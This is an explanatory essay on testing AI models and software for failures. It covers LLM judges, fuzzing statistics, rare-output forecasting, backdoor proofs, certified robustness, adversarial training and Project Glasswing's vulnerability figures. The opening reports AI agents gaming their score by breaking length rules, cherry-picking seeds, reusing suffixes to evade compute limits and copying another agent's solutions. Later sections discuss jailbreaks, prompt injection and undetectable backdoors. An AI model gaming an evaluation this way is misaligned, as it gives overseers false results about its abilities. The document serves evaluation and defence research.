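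The agents that redesigned attack algorithms in *Claudini* also learned to exploit their score. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 developed attacks on a safeguard model, which screens messages for a chatbot. The agent tried to lower the loss on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested its algorithms on 40 others.

In the first of two runs, the agent ran out of legitimate improvements after about 95 versions. It then made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried many random seeds and kept the best, and started each attack from the best suffix of the previous one. Reusing suffixes evaded the computing limit because each attack built on the computation done in earlier attacks. The best loss on the training request fell from 1.19 to 0.60 with chosen seeds, and to 0.03 with reused suffixes. These tricks did not work on the held-out requests, since a seed or suffix that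 works on one request may not work on another.

The held-out requests also exposed ordinary overfitting in algorithms that people had designed.

| Algorithm | Loss on the training request | Loss on held-out requests | Success on held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| The agent's best from the second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

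Anyone who chose the algorithm with the lowest training loss would have picked the least successful of the four.

The held-out test did not catch one shortcut. In the practice task with random tokens, the suffix was longer than the target text. Within eight attempts, an agent running GPT-5.5 noticed that it could put the target into the starting suffix. This works for any target, so testing on new random targets could not expose it. The agent reached a held-out loss of 0.04, the lowest of any agent. The researchers excluded the shortcut and told the agent not to use it, because they wanted better optimisers.

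The weakness appeared when the task changed to prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, where the shortcut did worse than the best tuned baseline. The agent's best algorithm without the shortcut beat that baseline, succeeding on 92 per cent of requests, although its held-out loss on random tokens was 2.10.

In another run, the GPT-5.5 agent noticed that a Claude agent was using the same processors, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. Testing the algorithm would not reliably catch this, because a copied algorithm may work well even though the run gives a false result about what the agent could invent without help.

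### Which checks catch which errors

For ordinary software, the best check is usually a saved input that anyone can run on a clean copy of the program. This takes little effort and shows whether the program crashes, but not whether an attacker could supply that input. Outsiders can't confirm Unit 42's 14,090 findings because they can't get the saved inputs.

Replaying a prompt is much weaker evidence. Moshood and colleagues sent each of the 312 flagged prompts to the model four more times, and the judge again classified about 80 per cent of the new replies as compliance, yet only 6 per cent of the flagged prompts were real failures. The model will keep answering a prompt that has become harmless, and a judge that misclassifies one reply will probably misclassify the next.

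Adding judges helps if their mistakes are independent. With three judges, each wrong on 1 per cent of harmless candidates, at least two would be wrong about the same candidate roughly three times in 10,000. Requiring two judges to agree would therefore cut the 100 false reports in the earlier example to about three. In practice, classifiers trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. It probably helps more to give the judges different jobs, with one checking whether the request is still harmful and another whether the reply provides what it asks for.

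Held-out tests work well against tricks that depend on particular training examples. But even when the judge makes no error, they can miss a trick that works across the whole task, such as the GPT-5.5 shortcut. Catching that kind of trick requires a different kind of test.

People can catch all these errors and consider what an attacker would gain, but they are slow and don't always agree. If each judgement took five minutes, three people would need 78 hours between them just to decide whether 312 variants were still harmful. It makes sense to replay failures and use judges first, then have people check what remains.

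The choice of cases for human review also matters. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the automatic scoring checked for specific actions but still sometimes went wrong, so human judges decided appeals. Contestants have little reason to appeal against a success they didn't earn, so appeals will mostly correct successes that were wrongly scored as failures.

### When two success rates can be compared

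Two attack success rates may differ even if the targets are equally vulnerable. In the same contest, 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of human submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini protected by Prompt Sandwiching. The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of its scenarios against the same model and defence, but a scenario counted as a success if at least one of up to 800 attempts worked. If each attempt had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, 800 attempts would produce at least one success about 80 per cent of the time. The two results are therefore compatible, though the contest used only one scenario for this defence.

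It also matters who makes the attempts. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8 per cent of contest submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7 per cent with it. The defence may have made the model easier to attack, but differences in contestants' skill or practice could also explain the increase. Nasr and colleagues note that many submissions may come from inexperienced people or from people who send the same thing repeatedly. The success rate therefore partly reflects contestants' experience and how often they repeat a submission.

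Judges can distort a comparison as well. If p is the true failure rate, t the share of real failures that the judge catches and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

tp + f(1 − p).

Suppose two models both fail on 10 per cent of prompts, and the judge catches 95 per cent of the failures. One model refuses in a single sentence, and the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of its harmless replies. The other explains its refusals at length, and the judge wrongly flags 15 per cent. The measured failure rates are 11.3 and 23 per cent, so the second model looks about twice as vulnerable.

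Something similar may have happened in the study by Moshood and colleagues. For each model, the classifiers judged variants of requests that the model had refused, and they flagged 11.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 7.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Human reviewers confirmed failures on 5 of 83 original requests for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 84 for Claude. These numbers are too small to rank the models, but they don't support the large difference that the classifiers found. A fair comparison needs the same goals and number of attempts for each target, and a human check of a random sample of each target's replies, including some that the judge didn't flag.

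### Who pays for false reports

A false report takes more work to investigate than to generate. Suppose someone sends all 120 reports from the earlier example to a volunteer project without checking them, and each takes two hours to investigate. The maintainers spend 240 hours, 200 of them on failures that don't exist. If they have ten hours a week, they need 24 weeks to get through the list, and a real vulnerability goes uninvestigated for an average of 12 weeks.

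A bug bounty, which pays people for reporting vulnerabilities, can encourage them to send reports they haven't checked. If a valid report earns $600 and one report in six is valid, each unchecked report is worth $100 on average to its sender. A language model can write one for far less, so sending every report is profitable unless the bounty program penalizes invalid ones. Requiring an input that reproduces the failure would move much of the checking back to the sender, but a maintainer would still have to decide whether an attacker could supply that input and what the attacker would gain.

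## What a search that finds nothing shows

Many searches find no failures. How reassuring this is depends on how the searcher chose the inputs, and is easiest to calculate for random inputs.

### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 inputs at random from those that users send, each independently of the others, and none makes the target fail. If each draw fails with probability p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time satisfies

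(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If 10,000 tests find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. This means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in 20 such rounds of testing would find nothing. The 95 per cent is not the probability that this particular target's failure rate is below the bound.

A product that people use a million times a day could meet this bound and still fail 300 times a day. It might also never fail, and the tests can't distinguish the two cases. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million tests without a failure.

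The tests also have to be independent. If the tester wrote 100 prompts and paraphrased each 100 times, and all versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, only 100 of the tests are independent and the bound is 3 per cent. The bound doubles if the oracle misses half of all failures.

A low failure rate on random tests does not limit an attacker, who chooses the inputs. A million random tests of the program with the four-byte password would almost certainly find nothing, and the tester could correctly report a failure rate below 3 in a million. But anyone who has the password can trigger the fault every time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives jailbreaks as a similar case, in which an adversary makes very rare inputs common.

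Testing with attacks instead of random inputs helps only if the attacks are strong. Published attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues examined, but adaptive attacks later broke those defences.

### Testing as species discovery

When a fuzzer has run for months without a crash, the residual risk is the probability that the next input reveals a failure. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates this risk with a method from ecology. Ecologists can't catch every insect in a rain forest, but they can estimate how much they have missed from the species they have caught only once or twice. In fuzzing, each input is an individual, and its species might be the path it takes through the program.

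The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next individual belongs to a new species is

f₁/n,

where n is the number of individuals sampled and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War while working on German naval codes, whose operators took three-letter groups from a book and chose some groups far more often than others. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* simulates this with 17,576 possible groups. After 2,000 messages, 1,009 groups had appeared, 802 of them only once, so the estimate was 802/2,000, or 0.401. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2 per cent used a group that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

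Let pᵢ be the probability of drawing species i. The chance that draw n discovers this species is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because the first n − 1 draws must miss it and the next must hit it. The chance of seeing the species exactly once in n draws is n times as large, because the single hit can come at any of the n draws. Summing over all species shows that the expected number seen exactly once is n times the chance that draw n discovers a new species. Dividing f₁ by n therefore gives that chance correctly on average, without requiring the total number of species.

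To connect this with failures, we can divide each path into two species, one for inputs that fail and one for inputs that don't. If no input has failed yet, every failing species is still undiscovered, so the probability that the next input fails can't exceed the probability that it belongs to a new species. This bound also covers faults on paths the fuzzer has already taken, such as the web server's division by zero.

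The Good-Turing estimate can be too low by chance. It is zero if no path is a singleton (seen exactly once), although a very rare fault may remain. For purely random fuzzing, the rule p ≈ 3/n also gives a smaller upper limit on the failure rate than Good-Turing does whenever there are more than three singletons. Good-Turing is more useful as a measure of how much new behaviour the fuzzer is still finding, which matters once the search learns from its results.

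### When the search learns

Both calculations assume that every input comes from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption because it mutates the inputs that reached new code. Its chance of finding a particular fault can therefore rise during the campaign, an effect researchers call adaptive bias.

In the earlier password example, a fuzzer that always mutates its newest input gets the first three bytes right after about 3,072 trials. Only one input has then taken the path for three correct bytes, while many have taken each of the other paths, so the Good-Turing estimate is 1 in 3,072. About four mutants later, another input takes that path. No path has now been taken only once, so the estimate falls to zero, yet the next mutant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing the password and triggering the fault. The record of clean runs is just as misleading, because most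 of those runs had no chance of failing.

In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme and Liyanage (2021) found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially understate the risk in guided campaigns. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls below her limit may stop far too early, and might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk down to that limit. In a more encouraging 2018 paper, Böhme ran AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and judged the estimators reasonably accurate despite this bias. The 2021 paper offers two new classes of estimator that account for the bias.

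Another proposal is to wait until the feedback has stopped helping. Some researchers think this has happened once the number of program elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. In February 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, published a plan for testing this. They define adaptive bias after n inputs as

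Γ(n) = [S_G(n + 1) − S_G(n)] − [S_B(n + 1) − S_B(n)],

where S_G and S_B are the numbers of species found by a guided and an unguided fuzzer. Γ is therefore the number of extra discoveries that guidance brings on the next input.

They plan to run both kinds of fuzzer on the same programs and compare their estimates of how much code is reachable. If the bias has faded at the proposed stopping point, the estimates should agree. But both estimates could be wrong in the same way, so they also plan to generate artificial programs in which the reachable code is known. They published the design before the results, which makes it harder to adjust the test to suit the outcome.

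### One run, many new pieces of code

The estimate can also be too high when the species are blocks of code. A run takes only one path but may execute thousands of blocks, and blocks often depend on one another, so a single unusual run can add many singletons at once.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program. There are four singletons after 99 runs, and the estimate is 0.04. The hundredth run enters a rarely used part of the program with very long paths, and the count jumps to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. This figure is an estimate of the average number of new blocks per run, but the tester wants the chance that a run contains any new block.

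Their correction counts runs instead of blocks, dividing the number of runs that contain at least one singleton by the total number of runs. In the example, the hundredth run raises the count from two to three, so the estimate goes from 0.02 to 0.03. A simple implementation would have to store all the blocks each run covered, so Lee and Böhme also devised a way to update the count without those records.

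On eight programs from FuzzBench, the correction's median error in estimating the chance of new coverage was one fifth of Good-Turing's. A tester who stopped at a fixed level of estimated risk would waste about seven times as much time with Good-Turing as with the correction. In tests based on actual bugs, the correction reduced the error in estimated residual risk by one to two orders of magnitude.

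Dependence between blocks raises the usual estimate, while adaptive bias lowers it. The two errors may partly cancel in a particular campaign, but a tester has no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. Correcting only for dependence could leave the estimate below the true risk. Lee and Böhme found errors up to an order of magnitude smaller when they tried their method on guided fuzzing, but most of their analysis assumes a fixed distribution.

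### The price of the next bug

If a campaign has stopped finding bugs, its owner may consider buying more computers. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what this would achieve by running more than four processor-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs. They ran LibFuzzer on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and on 25 from a Google test suite, each with at least one known vulnerability, and ran AFL on six others.

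For the main results, extra machines were simulated by dividing the time of each discovery by the number of machines, so a discovery after 64 minutes on one machine counted as a discovery after 8 minutes on eight. This assumes that machines share every useful input instantly and with no overhead. The assumption is generous, because in a small trial with 32 fuzzers, those that didn't share their inputs did little better than unguided ones.

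Böhme and Falk found that the number of additional discoveries grew at most with the logarithm of the number of machines. If doubling the machines brings one more bug, the bug after that requires doubling them again. In the Google test suite, a straight-line fit against this logarithm explained over 97 per cent of the variation in vulnerabilities found. By contrast, the time to find the same bugs again was inversely proportional to the number of machines. With 512 machines, LibFuzzer would need less than a minute to repeat almost six hours of discoveries. This second result comes from dividing the times, so it is only as reliable as the assumption about sharing.

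The first result makes sense if faults vary enormously in how hard they are to hit. Suppose a fuzzer needs on average 1,000 inputs to hit the easiest fault, 2,000 to hit the next, then 4,000, 8,000 and so on. Each doubling of the number of inputs brings roughly one more fault within reach. In general, the expected number of faults found after n random inputs is

S(n) = Σ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ],

where pᵢ is the probability of hitting fault i. If all the faults were equally hard to hit, the fuzzer would find most of them at about the same time and the law would fail.

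Böhme and Falk also imagine a company that has stopped finding bugs on 25,000 machines. It fuzzes for a month on 2.5 million machines, finds five new critical bugs and repairs them. How many more would an attacker find in a month with the same fuzzer on five million? By their law, a hundredfold increase brings five bugs, so a doubling brings

5 × log 2/log 100 ≈ 0.75.

If bugs turn up independently at this rate, the attacker has about a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one. The paper's introduction gives about 15 per cent or less, which is log 2/log 100 without the factor of five. This understates the attacker's chances by the paper's own premise.

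The law is still some reassurance, since an attacker using the same tool needs a hundred times as many machines to find five more bugs, although one more may be all he needs. The calculation also extends the law far beyond the data. Most campaigns lasted six hours, and those on OSS-Fuzz programs started without the projects' own sample inputs, because the fuzzer soon stopped making progress with them. When Böhme and Falk ran AFL on the library libxml2 for three months, coverage suddenly started rising faster. A better fuzzer would also change the probabilities. This can matter a lot, since other methods have found flaws after years of fuzzing by OSS-Fuzz.

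### Forecasting rare replies

A language model gives a tester more information than a program that either crashes or doesn't. A prompt that gets a refusal may get a harmful reply once in a million tries. The tester can often calculate the probability of a specific reply from the model's outputs, without waiting for that reply to occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the prompt's elicitation probability and use it to predict failures in much larger sets of prompts.

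They look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Suppose it follows this pattern:

| Prompts | Most effective prompt succeeds once in | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000,000 tries | measured |
| 1,000 | 10,000 tries | measured |
| 10,000 | 100 tries | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10 tries | forecast |

The probabilities are 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹, so the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts. To find such a pattern, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score,

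ψ = −log(−log p),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts a line of this kind for the upper tails of many distributions. Extending the line gives the forecast.

Low elicitation probabilities can add up over many prompts. If users send 500,000 prompts and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is over 99 per cent.

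Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the most effective of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the first method.

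Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the most effective prompt would succeed in more than half of its tries.

The method seems useful for a developer who expects more of the same kind of traffic. Jones and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who changes his prompts after seeing the replies, and there is no similar reason to rely on it in that case. They also tested forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but a straight line fitted to ten points could easily be inaccurate that far from the data.

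Wu and Hilton study a narrower problem in which they can check much smaller probabilities. They specified exactly how to generate random inputs for three language models, with one, two and four layers, and asked how often each model would rank a particular token first. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to find tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their methods had to estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 runs.

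Importance sampling was the most accurate approach, but it has to find inputs that produce the rare output. The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. The 65,536 runs thus yield 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial activations, some of which may produce the rare output even if no tested input did.

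Uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other, so the model may never produce some of these combinations. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this method tends to overestimate very rare events, while importance sampling often finds no example and returns zero. They also note that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

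Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches the rare output in stages. If each of nine stages keeps a tenth of the activations that survived the one before, the final probability is 0.1⁹, or 1 in a billion, though no single stage involves a rare event. The method was more accurate than the older activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the older method could score better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also used small models, so it is still unclear whether any of these methods would work on a chat model.

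### Triggers that no search can find

AI safety researchers use a thought experiment to show why it would be valuable to estimate risk without finding a failing input. Suppose a model behaves perfectly unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factorised. If the input contains them, the model does something terrible. The model can check for the primes with one multiplication, but a tester would have to factorise the number to trigger the failure.

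If both factors have 1,024 binary digits, a random guess at one of them succeeds less than once in 10³⁰⁷ tries. Guiding the search using feedback from the model doesn't improve the odds, because a nearly correct factor produces the same behaviour as any other wrong number. Training the model on every failure that testers find doesn't help either, since they find none. But the failure would become easy to trigger as soon as somebody published the factors.

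The example shows that no practical amount of testing can rule out such a model. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one, and there is no obvious reason why it should. Someone who examined the model's internals might still notice the multiplication. Wu and Hilton hope for methods that work even when finding a failing input is too hard, but theirs are a long way from handling this case.

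*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result about deliberate sabotage. Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The contractor adds a backdoor, a hidden rule that lets him get any application approved by changing a few details slightly.

The first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks for a valid signature hidden in the small details of the application. If there is one, it returns the answer the contractor chose, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The bank can test both versions on any number of applications, but it has no practical way to find one on which they differ, because that would require forging a signature.

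This guarantee assumes that forging the signature is computationally infeasible, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the bank can only query the classifier. If the bank can read the code, it may see the part that checks signatures.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the complete network and its training data. It applies to a much narrower kind of model, called random Fourier features, whose randomly chosen weights stay fixed during training. The contractor follows the training procedure faithfully but draws those weights from a secretly altered distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. A bank could block this attack by supplying the random numbers itself and checking that the contractor used them. The proof does not cover large networks whose weights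 all change during training, such as today's chat models, but that is not evidence that they are safe from backdoors.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a classifier can have an adversarial example for every input and still be practically indistinguishable from a robust one. A clean result from an efficient test therefore can't prove that a classifier from an untrusted supplier is robust, but the buyer can change how they use the classifier.

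### Certified robustness

Randomised smoothing turns any image classifier f into a new classifier, g, with a provable resistance to small changes. To label a picture x, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for every colour value. Jeremy Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same label to every picture within an ℓ2 distance of

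R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, p_B is the same probability for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Since p_B can't exceed 1 − p_A, testers often use the simpler and safe value R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and 99 per cent of noisy copies get the winning label, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1.

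The proof works because moving the picture a little moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little. An attacker who moves the picture by a distance r can, at worst, lower the share of copies with the winning label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). The label keeps its majority as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it by sampling. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the calculation for 10,000 clean tests applies, and p_A is at least 0.9997 with 95 per cent confidence. With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 1.7. Random sampling gives a guarantee here even against an attacker who chooses the picture, because the defender draws the noise. The proof makes no assumption about f, so the guarantee holds within the radius even if f contains a backdoor.

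Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49 per cent of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71 per cent by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification.

These radii are small. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 12. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 1.16 allows a change of less than 1/255. Raising σ can enlarge the radius, but the added noise hides the content of the picture, so f makes more mistakes. Smoothing is also slow, because each certificate requires running the network thousands of times.

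The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same for all inputs within a given radius, but not that the label is correct. A smoothed classifier may consistently label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The proof also does not cover an attacker who puts a bag over the sign, or a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel if the shift changes the image by more than the radius. The method is harder to apply to chat models because a jailbreak can replace the entire prompt, so a guarantee for prompts that differ by a few words would cover very few of the attacks in use.

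## Repairing what the search finds

Failures in programs and in trained models need very different repairs. In a program, the fault is usually at a known place. If a function copies a customer's name into a 32-byte buffer without checking its length, a programmer can add one line that rejects longer names. That line stops every name that is too long, including those that nobody has tried.

Developers can repair a chat model by training it further, since it has no single faulty line of code to correct. Suppose a tester finds that a model reveals a password when a web page contains a request for it written as a poem. The developer can train the model on this page and others like it, which slightly changes a great many of its weights. The model will probably refuse that request afterwards, but nobody can tell from the weights whether it will also refuse one written as a song. The developer has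 to search again to find out.

Software isn't always easier to repair than a learned model. The flaw in GhostScript survived because a programmer repaired one call to a function but overlooked another. The developer of the chat model could protect the password with ordinary code and never give it to the model.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training makes the search part of the training. Mądry and colleagues write its objective as

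min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the set of permitted perturbations and the average E is over pictures x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is the usual attack on a fixed network, while the outer minimisation changes the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures.

In practice, attacking and training alternate. The program takes a batch of pictures, runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on each against the current weights, and then takes one ordinary training step on the altered pictures with their original labels. The weights have changed by the time the same pictures come up again, so the program attacks them again.

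The training step treats each perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the slope of the worst-case loss equals the slope of the loss at the worst perturbation. Real networks aren't perfectly smooth and PGD may not find the true maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss still fell steadily.

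If the maximum loss over all permitted perturbations of an image is low enough, none of them can change the label the model assigns. But projected gradient descent (PGD) gives only a lower bound on that maximum, so a low training loss doesn't rule out a perturbation that changes the label.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, the network by Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2 per cent of them correctly after ordinary training and 87.3 per cent after adversarial training. The method also takes more computing. They used seven attack steps per picture, each with a forward and backward pass through the network, so training took roughly eight times as many passes as usual. The network must also be large, since small ones trained against PGD ended up giving every picture the same label. The top models on RobustBench have since recovered most of the lost accuracy,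 but with much bigger networks and far more data.

### Why a fixed list protects less

Collecting successful attacks once and training on that list would take less computation. Suppose a classifier recognises cats by adding points for ears and fur. It has four points to divide between the two features, and it answers "cat" when the features it sees total more than 1.5 points. It starts with 3 points for ears and 1 for fur. An attacker who can hide one feature hides the ears, which leaves 1 point, so the classifier no longer answers "cat".

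If the developer trains only on pictures with hidden ears, the best division is 0 points for ears and 4 for fur. The classifier then scores 4 on all of those pictures, but an attacker can reduce its score to 0 by hiding the fur. A developer who repeats the search during training would find this weakness and move points back to the ears. With small enough steps, the division settles near 2 and 2, so hiding either feature still leaves enough points.

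The fresh search also has to be good. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks at the larger perturbation sizes, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of examples but had no resistance to the multi-step PGD attack. KataGo's developers had a similar problem when they trained on ring positions and new adversaries found other rings. So did the developers of several language-model defences trained on example attacks.

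### Attack and retrain

The cycle is harder with text, because there may be no program that can check whether an attack succeeded. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried it with people as both attackers and judges. They wanted a system that could add a sentence to a short story and almost never describe a character being injured. One model wrote the sentences, and a classifier rejected those it classified as injurious.

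In the first of three rounds, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier labeled safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

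The average time to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. This is a modest improvement, since at 26 minutes each, a contractor would still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day. The remaining failures were milder and more often implied an injury than described one. Ziegler and colleagues measured these gains against the kinds of attack they had trained on, so a new kind might have found failures faster.

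Ordinary testing showed no improvement. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages in a test set of typical stories. Both had very strict thresholds and also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages, which mattered little here because the system could write another sentence.

OpenAI applied the cycle to the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas in December 2025. After its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections, the company trained a new version of the agent, concentrating on attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions the model receives.

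OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. The company doesn't expect prompt injection to ever be fully solved. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where it doesn't need an account, which limits the damage if an attack succeeds.

In later results, GPT-5.6 resisted GPT-Red's direct injections much better than it resisted some held-out attacks, so such training seems to carry over only partly to new attacks.

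### Project Glasswing

Individual software flaws are easier to repair, but there are now a great many of them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partner organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and tracks what happens to the findings. These are Anthropic's figures for the open-source work as of 2 November 2026.

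| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Some of the reported findings are unconfirmed. Outside reviewers had checked only 1,862 of the reported findings. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed reports.

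The firms confirmed 94 per cent of what they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that this includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix. The reports may therefore be much less useful to a maintainer than readers would expect from that figure. Stenberg (2026), who maintains cURL, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project joined Anthropic's free scanning service and on 5 November received 45 reported vulnerabilities, none of which a human had reviewed.

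The maintainers confirmed five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classified 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed repair would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The project had recently raised its requirements for calling something a vulnerability, which partly explains why so few reports qualified.

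Reports of serious flaws may be more reliable. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), penetration testers examined 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. Anthropic said that 85 of them were good enough to disclose and only one was wrong. The other 11 were real flaws, but they repeated another finding or a problem that was already known.

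### The slowest stage

Maintainers' time appears to limit repairs more than human review does, although Anthropic calls review the rate-limiting step. The firms have reviewed only one candidate in six, which limits the number of confirmed reports. But maintainers had patched just 12 per cent of the findings they received, so doubling the number of reviewers would mostly lengthen the maintainers' queue. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that some maintainers had asked for slower disclosure because they needed more time to design patches.

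At that point maintainers had patched 75 of 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, or 14 per cent. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure: the 90 days it allows for repairs had only begun, it had probably missed some patches released without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. The November figure covers all severities and many recent reports, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but they don't show maintainers catching up.

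Anthropic also reported that serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average. This average can include only flaws already patched. If the 75 patched flaws took two weeks each and the other 455 take six months each, the eventual average will be nearly 160 days.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, compared with 629 on the dashboard. The ledger had gained 15 fixes since September, while the total number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000. The ledger includes details of a finding only when its disclosure period ends, which may partly explain the lower count.

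VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also notes that the ledger's duplicates rose from two to over 1,600. Anthropic uses that label for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings, so VulnCheck seems to be wrong to take the rise as evidence that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic removed such duplicates from its totals in November, so the number of reported findings fell between October and November.

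In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. The ledger partly addresses the objection about trust. For each finding, it lists a hash, a short code computed from the report, so anyone can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed the report. But a hash is no evidence that the flaw is real, and outsiders can't examine most of the findings yet.

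Projects with enough people can work much faster. By 18 November, cURL's maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 problems they had learned about on 5 November. Some of the proposed patches were almost right, but more often the maintainers had to work through a long report and write the repair themselves. Stenberg says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial. Anthropic reports that companies used another of its models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and that they were this fast mostly because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

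### Disclosure and the law

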